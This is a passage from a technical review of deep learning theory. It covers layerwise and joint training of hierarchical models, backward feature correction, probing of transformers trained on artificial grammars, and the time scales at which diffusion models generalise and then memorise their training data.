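Three-layer networks trained in the ordinary way, with all layers changing together, had similar error to those trained layer by layer. In both cases, the two hidden layers began to represent the right features near P = d^1.5. The same reduction in dimension therefore seems to occur in joint training. But these measurements compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so they do not show which layer learned first during a run.

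### When the learner receives labels for every level

Intermediate labels make layerwise training possible for a much wider range of hierarchies. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* considers examples with many yes-or-no labels each, such as "curved line", "dark region" and "leaf" for a photograph. The lowest labels are simple functions of the input, and each higher label is a simple function of lower ones. A function is simple here if the sign of a polynomial of limited degree gives the answer. The learner receives all the labels for every training example, but no information about their levels or how they depend on one another.

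The network is a residual network that keeps a running score for every label. Each block contains fixed random neurons and output weights that start at zero. Layerwise training adjusts the output weights of one block at a time, using all the labels at once. Blocks above the one being trained have no effect yet, because their output weights are still zero.

The first block learns the level-1 labels. The next level usually takes more than one further block, because a simple function of the correct labels (+1 or −1) may not be a simple function of the first block's uncertain scores. For example, a score of 0.05 has the right sign for a positive label but is far from +1. Each further block reduces the loss on the labels already learned by a constant factor, which pushes their scores towards ±1. Once the scores are close enough, a block can learn the labels of the next level.

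With a million training examples, the theorem requires about 510 blocks per level for this sharpening, even with the most favourable values of its other constants. The proof relies on this condition, which is not an estimate of how many layers a real network needs.

With intermediate labels, the number of levels can grow as a power of the input size, whereas in the RHM it grows only as the logarithm of the string length. The top label could even be a cryptographic function of the input, which would probably be impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and top labels alone. The intermediate labels also satisfy the clean-signal condition, since the lower layers can learn their own targets directly.

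The paper argues that people provide such labels when they name the parts of things as well as the whole. Its simplified model treats a person's brain as a layered circuit, and each extra label as a majority vote over a few randomly chosen units at one depth. Enough of these votes at every depth form a learnable hierarchy with high probability, even though the learner never receives the value of any single unit. However, the paper notes that a training picture in a real data set often comes with only one of its labels, such as "dog" without "animal".

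### Order within a layer and order between layers

All these proofs fix the order of the layers in advance. The table separates each result's assumptions about that order from what it shows about a single layer.

| Result | What determines the order of the layers | What happens within a layer |
|---|---|---|
| RHM theorem | The training schedule | One regression fits all the groups at a level |
| Neural Low-Degree Filtering | The schedule, with much smaller starting weights in each successive layer | Features with larger \|λ\| grow faster at the start |
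| Gaussian hierarchical targets | The schedule, or a lower layer assumed to be perfect | The first layer finds all the directions together |
| Hierarchies of labels | The schedule | A block learns the labels that are simple functions of the current scores |

The experimenter also decides when to freeze one layer and start training the next, so the proofs do not predict the time between levels.

The derivation of Neural Low-Degree Filtering starts the upper layers with much smaller weights, which keeps them from interfering with the layer being trained while they are still untrained. If all the layers trained at once, these smaller weights would probably not make the lower layers learn first. In a two-layer linear network, the layer with the smaller weights changes faster, so the upper layer would move first.

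Dandi and colleagues compared layerwise and joint training in a four-layer fully connected network on the CIFAR-10 task. At each step, they took the eight strongest directions in every hidden layer's weights and measured how much the resulting features overlapped with those chosen by Neural Low-Degree Filtering. Under layerwise training, each layer's overlap rose during its own 200 steps and then stayed roughly constant. The schedule determined when each overlap could change but not whether it would rise, so the rises are evidence that each layer moved towards the predicted features. When all the layers trained together for 200 steps, their overlaps did not rise in such a clean sequence.

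## What changes when all layers learn at once?

Layerwise training freezes each layer once it is trained, so any errors in its features remain. In joint training, a lower layer keeps changing while the layers above it learn, which can remove errors it would make if trained alone. *Backward Feature Correction*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, names this process and proves that it occurs in one kind of deep network.

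### How an upper layer corrects a lower one

A simplified version of the paper's example has two stages:

y = x_1⁴ + α(x_1⁴ + x_2)²,

where α is small, say 0.1. The lower layer should learn h = x_1⁴, which accounts for much of the answer by itself. The upper layer should then learn (h + x_2)² from h and the raw input x_2.

Suppose the lower layer can compute squares of weighted sums of x_1² and x_2². If it trains alone, it fits the whole target as closely as it can. It can't represent the target's second term, which has degree eight, but a polynomial of degree four can still approximate part of that term. Depending on the input distribution, the best fit might be h′ = (x_1² + αx_2²)² instead of x_1⁴. The feature then has an error of order α.

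When the upper layer also trains, it can output α(h′ + x_2)² even with the flawed feature h′. Since h′ is wrong by order α and the term is multiplied by α, this output is wrong only by order α². The upper layer now accounts for most of the second term, which leaves much less for the lower layer to fit, so the lower layer's error falls to order α². That makes the upper layer more accurate, and the cycle repeats. The table traces this process for α = 0.1 and x_1 = x_2 = 1.

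| Weight on x_2² in the lower layer | Lower feature h′ (correct value 1) | Upper term (correct value 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.488 |
| 0.01 | 1.020 | 0.408 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.4008 |

These rounds overlap in joint training because both layers change at every step. In layerwise training, the weight stays at 0.1, and every later layer has to build on the flawed feature.

A lower layer can also fit its part of the target perfectly and still be of no use to the layer above. For example,

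x_1⁴ + x_2⁴ = ⅕(x_1² + 2x_2²)² + ⅕(2x_1² − x_2²)².

If the upper layer needs x_1⁴ and x_2⁴ separately, two neurons that have learned the right-hand side do not supply them. Extra neurons solve this problem. A neuron that computes (ax_1² + bx_2²)² outputs a mixture of x_1⁴, x_1²x_2² and x_2⁴, so three such neurons, each with its own random a and b, are enough for the upper layer to recover all three terms by weighted sums.

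### What the theorem covers

Each neuron in the theorem's network squares a weighted sum of its inputs. Every layer above the lowest trainable one takes input from the layer directly below it and from at least one much earlier stage. The final output sums contributions from all the layers.

The targets are networks of the same form, with L layers and degree 2^L. Each layer must contribute much less to the output than the one below it, which the paper calls an information gap. The number of hidden features must also shrink quickly from layer to layer, and L may grow only very slowly with the input dimension d. Under these conditions, the network reaches any error ε using a number of examples and steps polynomial in d/ε.

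The proof also bounds the error in the hidden features. Let α_j be the size of layer j's contribution to the target. Once the layers up to ℓ have fitted as much of the target as they can, the typical error in the features of layer j is at most about α_{ℓ+1}/α_j. The table applies this bound to three trainable layers with contributions of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

| Layers trained so far | Error in lowest layer | Error in middle layer | Error in top layer |
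|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | – | – |
| Lowest and middle | 0.01 | 0.1 | – |
| All three, to a total error of 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The lowest layer is the most accurate at every stage, but it reaches its final accuracy only when the top layer has learned too.

The algorithm is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. It starts training the layers in order, adding each one when the loss falls below a set threshold, while the lower layers continue to train. Each layer also has a compact copy of its weights, and a penalty keeps the copy and the original in agreement. Because of the staggered start, the theorem does not show that lower layers would learn first if all of them started together. The paper states that upper layers do not learn complex signals until the lower ones are ready in any case, and in its experiments staggered and simultaneous starts gave almost the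 same accuracy.

The paper argues that layerwise training fails on these targets, but does not prove it. It proves limits for kernel methods, regression on fixed features and two-layer networks. The proof that layerwise training can learn the RHM does not contradict the argument, because with the RHM's class labels, the lowest layer has nothing from higher levels to approximate.

Training the layers together does not guarantee that errors in the lower layer get corrected. An earlier paper, *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), also analyzes two hidden layers trained simultaneously, on targets of the form F(x) + αG(F(x)). The network's output becomes accurate to order α², but in the proof the lower layer's version of F still has an error of order α. *Backward Feature Correction* later pointed out that applying a kernel method twice would achieve the same output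 error.

### Freezing layers in image networks

Freezing experiments can test whether lower layers in practical networks need this correction. *Backward Feature Correction* reports such tests on a 34-layer residual network that classifies CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one test, the researchers trained only the lowest nine convolutional layers, then froze some or all of them and trained the rest of the network.

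| Layers frozen after the first stage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

The nine layers had reached 67.3% without the others. Adding all the upper layers raised this by only 2.5 points, while letting layers 2 to 9 change as well added another 10. Yet the weights of the nine layers hardly had to change. Their average correlation with the weights from full joint training was 0.965, while their correlation with the random starting weights was 0.051.

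This is strong evidence that lower layers learn their best features only when trained together with the upper ones, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A layer that trains alone may approximate higher-level structure, as in the polynomial example, but it may also discard information that only later layers could have used. Unfreezing the layer would fix both problems.

### Hidden symbols in transformers trained on grammars

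The photographs have no known levels, so these tests cannot show when each level is learned. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next letter in strings from artificial grammars. In their hardest grammar, each level has three symbols, every rule produces two or three symbols, and a string can have up to 729 letters. Many stretches of letters can be read in several ways, and only the rest of the string can determine which reading is right.

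After training the network, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a linear probe on its last layer could predict, for each letter, the hidden symbol above it at every level of the tree. The probe could combine activations from all positions in the string, but its weights depended only on position, not on the string's contents, so it had little ability to infer the tree on its own.

The probe gets some information even from an untrained network, so the useful measure is the improvement over that baseline. The table shows the probe's accuracy during training, in percent. The first and last rows come from Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar. They do not name the grammar used for the intermediate checkpoints, but the final values match those for the hardest one.

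| Training steps | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| 2,500 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 25,000 | 100 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |

The levels appear from the bottom up even though all the layers train together. After 2,500 steps, the network encoded level 1 almost perfectly, but level 5 no better than before training. Accuracy was halfway from its baseline to its final value after about 4,600 steps for level 3, 21,000 for level 4 and 35,000 for level 5. The gaps between levels do not follow a constant ratio, and they depend on the architecture. In a transformer whose attention uses the relative distance between letters, the halfway points for levels 4 and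 5 came at roughly 4,000 and 8,000 steps.

The lower levels also kept improving while the network learned the higher ones. Between 25,000 and 100,000 steps, accuracy rose by about 12 points at levels 4 and 5, and by almost 4 points at level 3. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to backward feature correction and conclude that all the layers must train together. But they did not freeze any layers in this experiment, and level 3 might have continued to improve slowly without correction from the higher layers. Freezing the layers that encode level 3 at 25,000 steps would show which explanation is right.

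The table shows the order of the levels but not of the layers, because the probe read only the last layer. When Allen-Zhu and Li probed all 12 layers of trained networks, they found the higher levels only in the deeper layers, much as in convolutional networks trained on the RHM.

The training task also matters. DeBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in masked letters, ended at 77.5% for level 5. Allen-Zhu and Li expected this because the nearby letters are usually enough to fill in a masked one.

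### A model in which every layer moves at once

A theory of joint training should not need to assume that some layers start training before others. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses a deep network in which all layers train from the first step with the same learning rate.

The input is a K-dimensional table of independent Gaussian numbers, with d entries along each side, so it is a square for K = 2 and a cube for K = 3. The target processes it in K layers. Layer r takes weighted sums along one side of the table, using an unknown unit vector θ_r as the weights, and applies the same nonlinear function φ to every sum. Each layer removes one dimension, and the last outputs a single number y. The target is therefore a convolutional network whose patches do not overlap. With K = 4 and d = 100, the input has 100 million numbers, but the target has only 400 unknown weights.

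Bruna assumes that φ is smooth and that its average slope κ is not zero, so φ has an information exponent of 1. The hidden vectors must also be spread out, with no entry much larger than 1/√d. Random vectors satisfy this with high probability. Finally, K stays fixed as d grows.

The learner has the same structure, with its own vector w_r in each layer. Let q_r = w_r·θ_r be the overlap in layer r, which starts at about 1/√d in size. Early in training, the overlaps approximately follow

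dq_r/dt = c · (product of the overlaps in all the other layers).

No layer can make much progress while the others are close to zero. Multiplying both sides by q_r gives the same right-hand side for every layer, so all the squared overlaps grow at the same rate. Suppose K = 4, with one overlap starting at 0.2 and the rest at 0.1. When the rest reach 0.5, the one that started ahead has reached only 0.53. A layer's position in the network gives it no advantage in this equation, and the layers leave the plateau almost together, like the layers of a balanced linear network when a new mode arrives.

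If all the overlaps are equal, the equation becomes dq/dt = cq^(K−1), which is also the equation for a single neuron learning a target with information exponent K. Bruna proved that online gradient descent needs about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring every overlap clearly above zero, which matches the number for the single neuron. Bringing the overlaps close to 1 takes only about d^(K/2)·log d more examples.

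A spectral method can find the same vectors without gradient descent:

1. Multiply each input table by its answer y and average the results. For large d, this average is close to κ^K times the table whose entries are products of one weight from each hidden vector.
2. Rearrange the average into a matrix that is as close to square as possible.
3. Recover the hidden vectors from the strongest singular mode of this matrix.

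This takes about d^⌈K/2⌉ examples, where ⌈K/2⌉ is K/2 rounded up. The table compares the leading terms for d = 100, without constants or logarithms.

| K | Gradient descent, d^(K−1) | Spectral method, d^⌈K/2⌉ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

For K ≥ 4, the length of the plateau depends more on the training method than on the information in the data. Online gradient descent uses each example once, while the network's weights contain almost no signal, whereas the spectral method pools all the examples before searching for a pattern.

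Bruna's theorem assumes two conditions that differ from ordinary training. First, every overlap must start with the right sign and not be too small, but random vectors give four positive overlaps only one time in 16. Second, the learner maximises the correlation between its output and the answer instead of minimising squared error. Squared error adds a gradient that depends only on the size of the learner's own output. This gradient is of order d^(−1/2), while the useful one is of order d^(−(K−1)/2). With K = 4 and d = 100, these are 0.1 and 0.001.

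In simulations, Bruna trained networks with d = 16, 32 and 64, starting each with non-negative overlaps. With the correlation objective, all 30 runs succeeded for K = 2 and for K = 3, but only 14 of 30 did for K = 4. With squared error, 27 of 30 runs succeeded for K = 2, 14 for K = 3 and 3 for K = 4. The failures with squared error fit the theory. But the correlation objective also failed in more than half the runs at K = 4, so the large-d result is not a reliable guide to deep networks of this size.

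The model is also far from the usual RHM, which has small groups of symbols and many levels. In Bruna's notation, this corresponds to a small, fixed d and a growing K. He leaves this case open because his approximations no longer hold there.

### Which layers settle first?

*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites work that found that lower layers learn before higher ones. Before researchers compared layers directly, many had expected the opposite, which the paper describes as the classic belief. The usual reason, given by Singh, De and colleagues (2015) in *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, was that gradients can shrink on their way down through the network, so the layers near the input receive very small updates.

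Much of that evidence comes from comparing a layer's representation during training with its representation at the end. Raghu and colleagues did this in 2017 with SVCCA, a similarity measure that finds directions along which two sets of activations correlate. In their convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers reached their final representations before the later layers did. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites this result and a 2024 replication on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints.

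Its own measurements on Pythia show a less clear pattern. The paper represents each layer by a dictionary of typical activations and compares the dictionaries from different checkpoints. In models with 70 to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers settled before training ended, both during the last third of the run. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also found that the earliest Pythia layers change little after the initial phase, but that the largest changes occur in the middle of the network. These findings support the idea that the lowest layers settle before the others, but not that all layers settle in order from bottom to top.

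Comparing representations also makes lower layers appear to settle earlier, even when the weights of all layers settle at the same pace. The output of layer 6 depends on the weights of layers 1 to 6, so it changes whenever any of them changes. Suppose that each of the six layers adds an equal amount of change to the representation, and that this amount halves every 1,000 steps. The output of layer 6 then changes six times as much as that of layer 1, and this change takes about 2,600 more steps to fall below any given threshold.

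*LCA loss change allocation for neural network training* avoids this problem by dividing each change in the loss among the network's individual weights. By that measure, learning is synchronised across layers, and several layers often make their largest contributions on the same training step. This is evidence against the idea that each layer starts learning only after the one below has stopped, though the layers could still finish at different times.

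A layer may also seem settled because it had little to learn. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* reports that some layers of a trained network can be reset to their starting weights without harming performance, and that many of these barely change during training. Layers that barely change are similar to their final state from the start, whether or not they have learned anything.

### Finished learning, smoother loss or vanishing gradients?

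*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives several explanations for why lower layers settle early and notes that some of them conflict. Lower layers might stop changing because they have found the best features, or because their gradients fade as the loss falls, which could happen before they find those features.

*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* (2023) attributes the speed of the lower layers to a smoother loss. The minima are flatter with respect to these layers' weights, so their gradients are more stable from step to step. The paper also reports that lower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target, which vary slowly with the input. Smoothness can explain why a layer settles quickly, but the features it settles on may not be the best it could learn.

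Under the vanishing-gradient explanation, the lower layers should learn slowly if their gradients are tiny from the start, but most of these measurements show the opposite. If the gradients fade only later, the lower layers could learn quickly and then stall, in which case larger steps should improve them further.

The CIFAR-100 freezing tests suggest that a layer can settle before it has finished learning. The nine layers trained alone had weights very close to those from joint training, but the network still lost about ten points when they stayed frozen. Because those layers settled without the upper ones, the test does not show what a settled layer lacks in an ordinary run, but it does show that a small further change in the weights can matter a great deal. In the theorem's error bounds, too, the lowest layer reaches any given accuracy first but keeps improving until the top layer has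 learned.

Splitting an ordinary training run into three copies when layer 1 seems settled could distinguish these explanations. One copy would continue unchanged, one would continue with layer 1 frozen, and one would train layer 1 at a higher learning rate. If layer 1 had finished learning, all three should end with about the same accuracy. If its gradients had faded too soon, freezing it would barely reduce accuracy, but the higher learning rate would improve it. If the upper layers were still correcting layer 1, freezing it would lower the final accuracy. The smoother-loss account predicts that, before the split, gradients from different batches agree more closely in layer 1 than in the layers above.

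## Why do some models generalise before they memorise?

Higher levels take longer to learn, so a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset may start to memorise its examples before it has learned the highest ones. This conflict is clearest in diffusion models, because a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce its training examples.

### Why a perfect denoiser copies its data

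Suppose a denoiser trains on P examples with added noise of variance σ². A noisy input x could have come from any of them, but a nearby one is more probable. The squared error on the training set is lowest when the output is the average of all the examples, weighted by these probabilities:

D(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) x_i, with w_i(x) proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / (2σ²)).

If the training examples are the numbers 0 and 1 and the noisy input is 0.4, a perfect denoiser outputs 0.475 at noise level σ = 1, a blend of the two examples. At σ = 0.3 it outputs about 0.25, and at σ = 0.1 it outputs 0.00005, almost a copy of the nearer example. The last steps of generation happen at low noise, where this denoiser pulls every sample onto a training example. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that a perfect denoiser avoids this only if the training set grows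 exponentially with the dimension of the data.

In practice, diffusion models produce plenty of new images, so they must stop short of this minimum. Favero and colleagues found that networks easily large enough to memorise still generalised first, so the common explanation that the networks are too small to reach the minimum cannot account for every case.

### Larger training sets delay copying

The image models were U-Nets with about half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. At regular checkpoints, each model generated 32,768 images. A generated image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

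At first, the loss on the training pictures and the loss on held-out pictures fell together. They separated at time τ_mem, and the model began to produce copies of training pictures. By the end of training, the copy rate was 1% for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. τ_mem grew roughly in proportion to the number of training pictures, P. A line fitted to training sets of at most 2,048 pictures predicted τ_mem for 16,384 pictures to within 12%.

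A model trained on 16,384 pictures and stopped at τ_mem copied none of them, and the statistical distance between its images and real ones (the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID) was at its minimum of 5.4. With more training, the FID rose.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and had both generate images from the same random noise. Before τ_mem, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so what they had learned by then must have come from faces in general. After τ_mem, each model drifted towards its own training set.

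The text model was a 165-million-parameter transformer that fills in masked characters. It trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, each 256 characters long. Its losses also separated at a time proportional to P, and it then reproduced training passages with a few wrong letters. Favero and colleagues found the same scaling when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model.

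Both teams ruled out the possibility that a model simply memorises an example after seeing it a certain number of times. This could have explained the results because, with a fixed batch size, doubling the training set halves how often each example comes up. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so after τ steps the model had seen each example τ times, whatever the value of P. They still found that τ_mem was proportional to P. In two-layer networks with P = 128, Favero and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 examples to all 128, and τ_mem hardly changed.

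### Two time scales from a fixed kernel

Favero and colleagues explained the factor of P with a lazy network, which acts as a fixed kernel K(x, y). The network learns the score, which points towards more probable samples. They split the score of the training set into a population part, which is the score of the distribution that the examples came from, and a second part that depends on which examples are in the training set. At low noise, the second part mostly points towards x_i around each example x_i, and is close to −(x − x_i)/σ².

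Let e be the error that remains at training time τ. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks it as

de/dτ = −T e, where (T e)(x) = (1/P) Σ_j ⟨K(x, x_j + σz) e(x_j + σz)⟩.

The brackets mean an average over the random noise z. An error pattern that T multiplies by λ shrinks as e^(−λτ), so it takes a time of about 1/λ to learn.

A pattern in the population part extends over the whole data distribution, so all P terms of the sum contribute. Their average settles to a fixed value as P grows, and so does λ. The learning time τ_gen therefore does not depend on P.

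An inward field around a single example is different, because it is zero near all the others. Only one term of the sum survives, and it carries the weight 1/P. The field also points in opposite directions on opposite sides of x_i, so any constant part of the kernel cancels. What remains is the small amount by which the kernel changes over a distance σ. If this is proportional to σ^ν, then

λ ≈ C σ^ν / P, and τ_mem is at least of order P/σ^ν.

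The exponent ν depends on how smooth the kernel is at short distances. It is 1 for lazy ReLU networks and 2 for kernels built from smooth random features. Suppose C = 1, ν = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the slowest population pattern has λ = 0.01. The network learns the population part by τ ≈ 100 for any training set size, but it needs τ ≈ 10,000 to fit the individual detail of 1,000 examples and τ ≈ 100,000 to fit that of 10,000 examples.

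Favero and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result than this. The inward field is generally a mixture of patterns with different λ, and Cσ^ν/P is the weighted average of these λ, so the slowest pattern takes at least P/(Cσ^ν). Some could be faster, but since no λ is negative, patterns with λ more than ten times the average can make up at most a tenth of the field's squared size. The proof also assumes a fixed noise level much smaller than the distance between examples.

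In simulations of two-layer ReLU networks, τ_mem grew in proportion to P and to 1/σ, as predicted for ν = 1. The same scaling held when the networks started in the feature-learning regime, which the derivation does not cover.

### The whole spectrum in a random-feature model

Bonnaire and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on small greyscale versions of the CelebA faces. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps for every training set size, and copying began after about 300 steps per training image. By these figures, the two times are equal at about 330 images. With fewer images, the model starts to copy before image quality stops improving. With 10,000 images, copying starts about 2.9 million steps after image quality stops improving.

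Wider networks generalised and memorised sooner. Doubling the width halved both τ_gen and τ_mem, so the crossing point stayed about the same across the tested sizes, from 1 to 16 million parameters.

Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with H hidden neurons, frozen random first-layer weights and Gaussian data. They let the input dimension, H and P all become very large in fixed proportion. Their calculation gives the full distribution of learning rates, whereas the argument of Favero and colleagues bounds one time scale. When H is much larger than P, the rates that matter fall into two separate groups. The fast group does not depend on P, and the slow group gives a memorisation time of order P. When P is larger than H, the network cannot fit each example's own detail and does not memorise even after unlimited training. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the equations for the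 rates with the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics. Their result is more detailed than the kernel bound but applies to a much narrower class of models and data.

The follow-up paper *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traced the slow group to the way diffusion training reuses each clean example many times with different noise. If every example were paired with only one noise pattern, the training inputs would be independent and the slow group would not exist.

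They also extended the theory to larger training sets, whose size P is between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the input dimension. A lazy network then learns the polynomial components of the score in order of degree, lowest first. Learning the component of degree p takes a time of about d^(p−1), and fitting individual examples takes about P/d. The table gives these times for d = 100, without constant factors.

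| P | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Individual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 | 100 | Not learned | 1,000 |
| 10⁷ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With 10⁵ examples, the network learns the first two degrees and then starts to overfit. With 10⁷, it has enough data and time to learn the third degree as well. In this theory, overfitting remains partial at any fixed k because full copying requires P to grow faster than every power of d.

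Urfin and colleagues tested the role of the slow group in a U-Net trained on 256 faces. The two groups were present at the start and stayed separate while the network's features changed. A penalty that damped only the slow group prevented any copies for 10,000 steps without raising the test loss. Without the penalty, about half of the generated faces were copies by then. This is strong evidence that the slow group causes the copying in a non-lazy network.

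### Partial generalisation on the Random Hierarchy Model

"Partly generalised" is hard to define for photographs, but for the RHM it means that generated strings obey the rules up to some level and break those above it. For example, Favero and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 strings from the five-level grammar with m = 3. The five levels need about 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 examples, so 1,024 is borderline for level 3 and too few for levels 4 and 5. The model met the rules of levels 4 and 5 only by copying training strings. Anyone who measured only whether strings were legal would wrongly conclude that the model had finally learned the top of the hierarchy, when it had stopped producing new strings.

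Two models trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings gave similar outputs until τ_mem and then diverged, like the two face models. They had therefore learned the lower levels of the grammar itself, even though neither had enough data to learn all of it.

In the smaller grammar with m = 4 and L = 3, which needs about 4,096 examples, models trained on 256 or 1,024 strings produced fully legal strings only by copying their training strings. Models trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings produced new legal strings before they copied any.

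### A phase diagram in P and τ

These results fit into one diagram, with training set size P on the horizontal axis and training time τ on the vertical axis. Write τ*_ℓ ≈ aP*_ℓ for the time it takes to learn level ℓ, and τ_mem ≈ cP for the start of copying, where a and c depend on the network and the optimiser. A model generates new strings that obey level ℓ when

P > P*_ℓ and aP*_ℓ < τ < cP.

Each level has a lower limit on τ, which is a horizontal line. The upper limit is a diagonal line that rises with P, and the model memorises above it. Below the diagonal, the model generalises partially once τ passes the lines for some levels, and fully once τ passes them all.

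For the five-level grammar, the formula predicts the following. Only the row for 1,024 strings is an experiment that Favero and colleagues ran.

| P | Levels learned before copying |
|---|---|
| 256 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 and 2 |
| 4,096 | 1 to 4 |
| 16,384 | All five |

The diagram shows two reasons a model can make mistakes at the top levels. If a model trained on 16,384 strings is stopped early, it makes mistakes that more training would fix. Changing the stopping time would not help a model trained on 1,024 strings, which makes the same kind of mistake because it starts copying its training strings before it could learn those levels.

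If c were much smaller than a, a model with just enough examples for level ℓ would start copying before it had time to learn the level. This did not happen in the three-level grammar, where a model with 4,096 examples, roughly the minimum, brought its errors below 15% before it memorised. Neither constant comes from a theory of the RHM, so whether c exceeds a in other models has to be tested by experiment.

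On real data, Favero and colleagues expect a smoother progression than these sharp lines suggest.

### Unbalanced data

The diagram also treats all examples alike. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied random-feature models trained on two classes that differ in variance, average or frequency. Variance mattered most. The model generalised sooner on the higher-variance class and also memorised it sooner. Making a class rarer delayed generalisation but brought memorisation forward. Strong imbalance could therefore reverse the order that variance alone would give.

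Nicoletti and colleagues tested the predictions with U-Nets trained on 8,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. Each model learned sneakers, the class with the lowest variance, together with one other class. Sneakers made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures. They counted a class as memorised once a third of its generated images were copies. The gap between the two classes' memorisation times tended to be larger when the other class had higher variance, and generally shrank as sneakers became rarer.

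When a model learns several classes, no single stopping time may therefore suit all of them. When training stops, the model may already be copying examples from one class while still learning another. The kernel bound does not account for this because it gives examples from every class the same time scale, P/σ^ν. Nicoletti and colleagues' theory covers only differences in average and variance, so it does not show what happens when one class has a deeper hierarchy than another. They also cite Merger and Goldt (2026), who found that models are more likely to memorise examples in sparse regions of the data.

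### What the kernel argument leaves out

The kernel argument explains the diagonal in the phase diagram well, but explains almost nothing about the horizontal lines. It shows that the time needed to learn the population score does not depend on P, but for the RHM we also need to know how that time divides among the levels. A fixed kernel would probably predict this division incorrectly. A rule at level ℓ can depend on all s^ℓ letters below it, so it can have degree s^ℓ. In the theory of Urfin and colleagues, learning a component of that degree takes time of order d^(s^ℓ − 1), so each further level would multiply the exponent by about s. The trained U-Nets needed only about m times as many steps for each further level.

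Feature-learning networks merge synonyms during training, which changes their features and therefore the kernel. Experiments with these networks suggest that the delay before memorisation remains despite this change. The experiments do not explain when each merger happens, and Urfin and colleagues state that a rigorous treatment of the feature-learning regime is still an open problem.

### Feature learning and overfitting in one model

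Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a network that does change its features, though it has only one to find. The targets are single-index functions with random errors in the labels, y = φ(u·x) + noise, and the network has H hidden neurons with output weights of ordinary size at the start. They let H and P grow together, keeping P/(Hd) fixed. If t is measured so that the network learns the direction u by t ≈ 1, training has three stages:

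- Up to t of order 1, the network finds u, and the training and test errors fall together.
- Between 1 and H, the training error falls slowly and the test error hardly changes.
- From about t = H, the network fits the noise in the labels. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

The size of the output weights explains the delay. A network with small output weights cannot fit random noise, however its first layer is arranged. The output weights must first grow to order √H, or about 100 for H = 10,000, and they grow slowly. As they grow, the neurons' overlap with u shrinks to about 1/√H, so the network loses the feature it had learned. Imai and colleagues found that very wide networks similarly lost a learned feature, but their loss on the target kept falling.

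Montanari and Urbani derived these stages with a non-rigorous method that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with the results. They proved only that the gap between training and test error stays small as long as t is well below H^(1/4), which is 10 for H = 10,000.

Larger networks overfit later in Montanari and Urbani's limit, where the training set grows with the width. This does not conflict with Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that wider U-Nets copied training examples sooner, because they compared widths at the same training set size P.

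Overfitting also has different consequences in regression and diffusion models. In regression, label noise is random error from outside, and a large network can sometimes fit it with little harm to its predictions. Favero and colleagues point out that in a diffusion model, the part specific to the training set has a definite structure around every example, and a model that fits it completely can only copy training examples.

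The early stage of feature learning depends on the initial weights. When Montanari and Urbani initialised the output weights at order √H, the network was lazy at first and quickly learned the best linear approximation to the target. Its first-layer weights then moved a long way, but in directions perpendicular to u, so the training error fell while the test error did not change. If the initial weights exceeded a threshold, the network fitted all its noisy training data in this way without ever finding the feature.

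## Why do other models memorise before they generalise?

A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can only copy it, but a classifier that labels every training example correctly may be right or wrong on new ones, because many functions fit the same labels. Further training can move a network from a function that fails on new data to one that succeeds. Researchers call this grokking when the network fits its training data early but learns to answer new examples correctly only much later.

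### Division modulo 97

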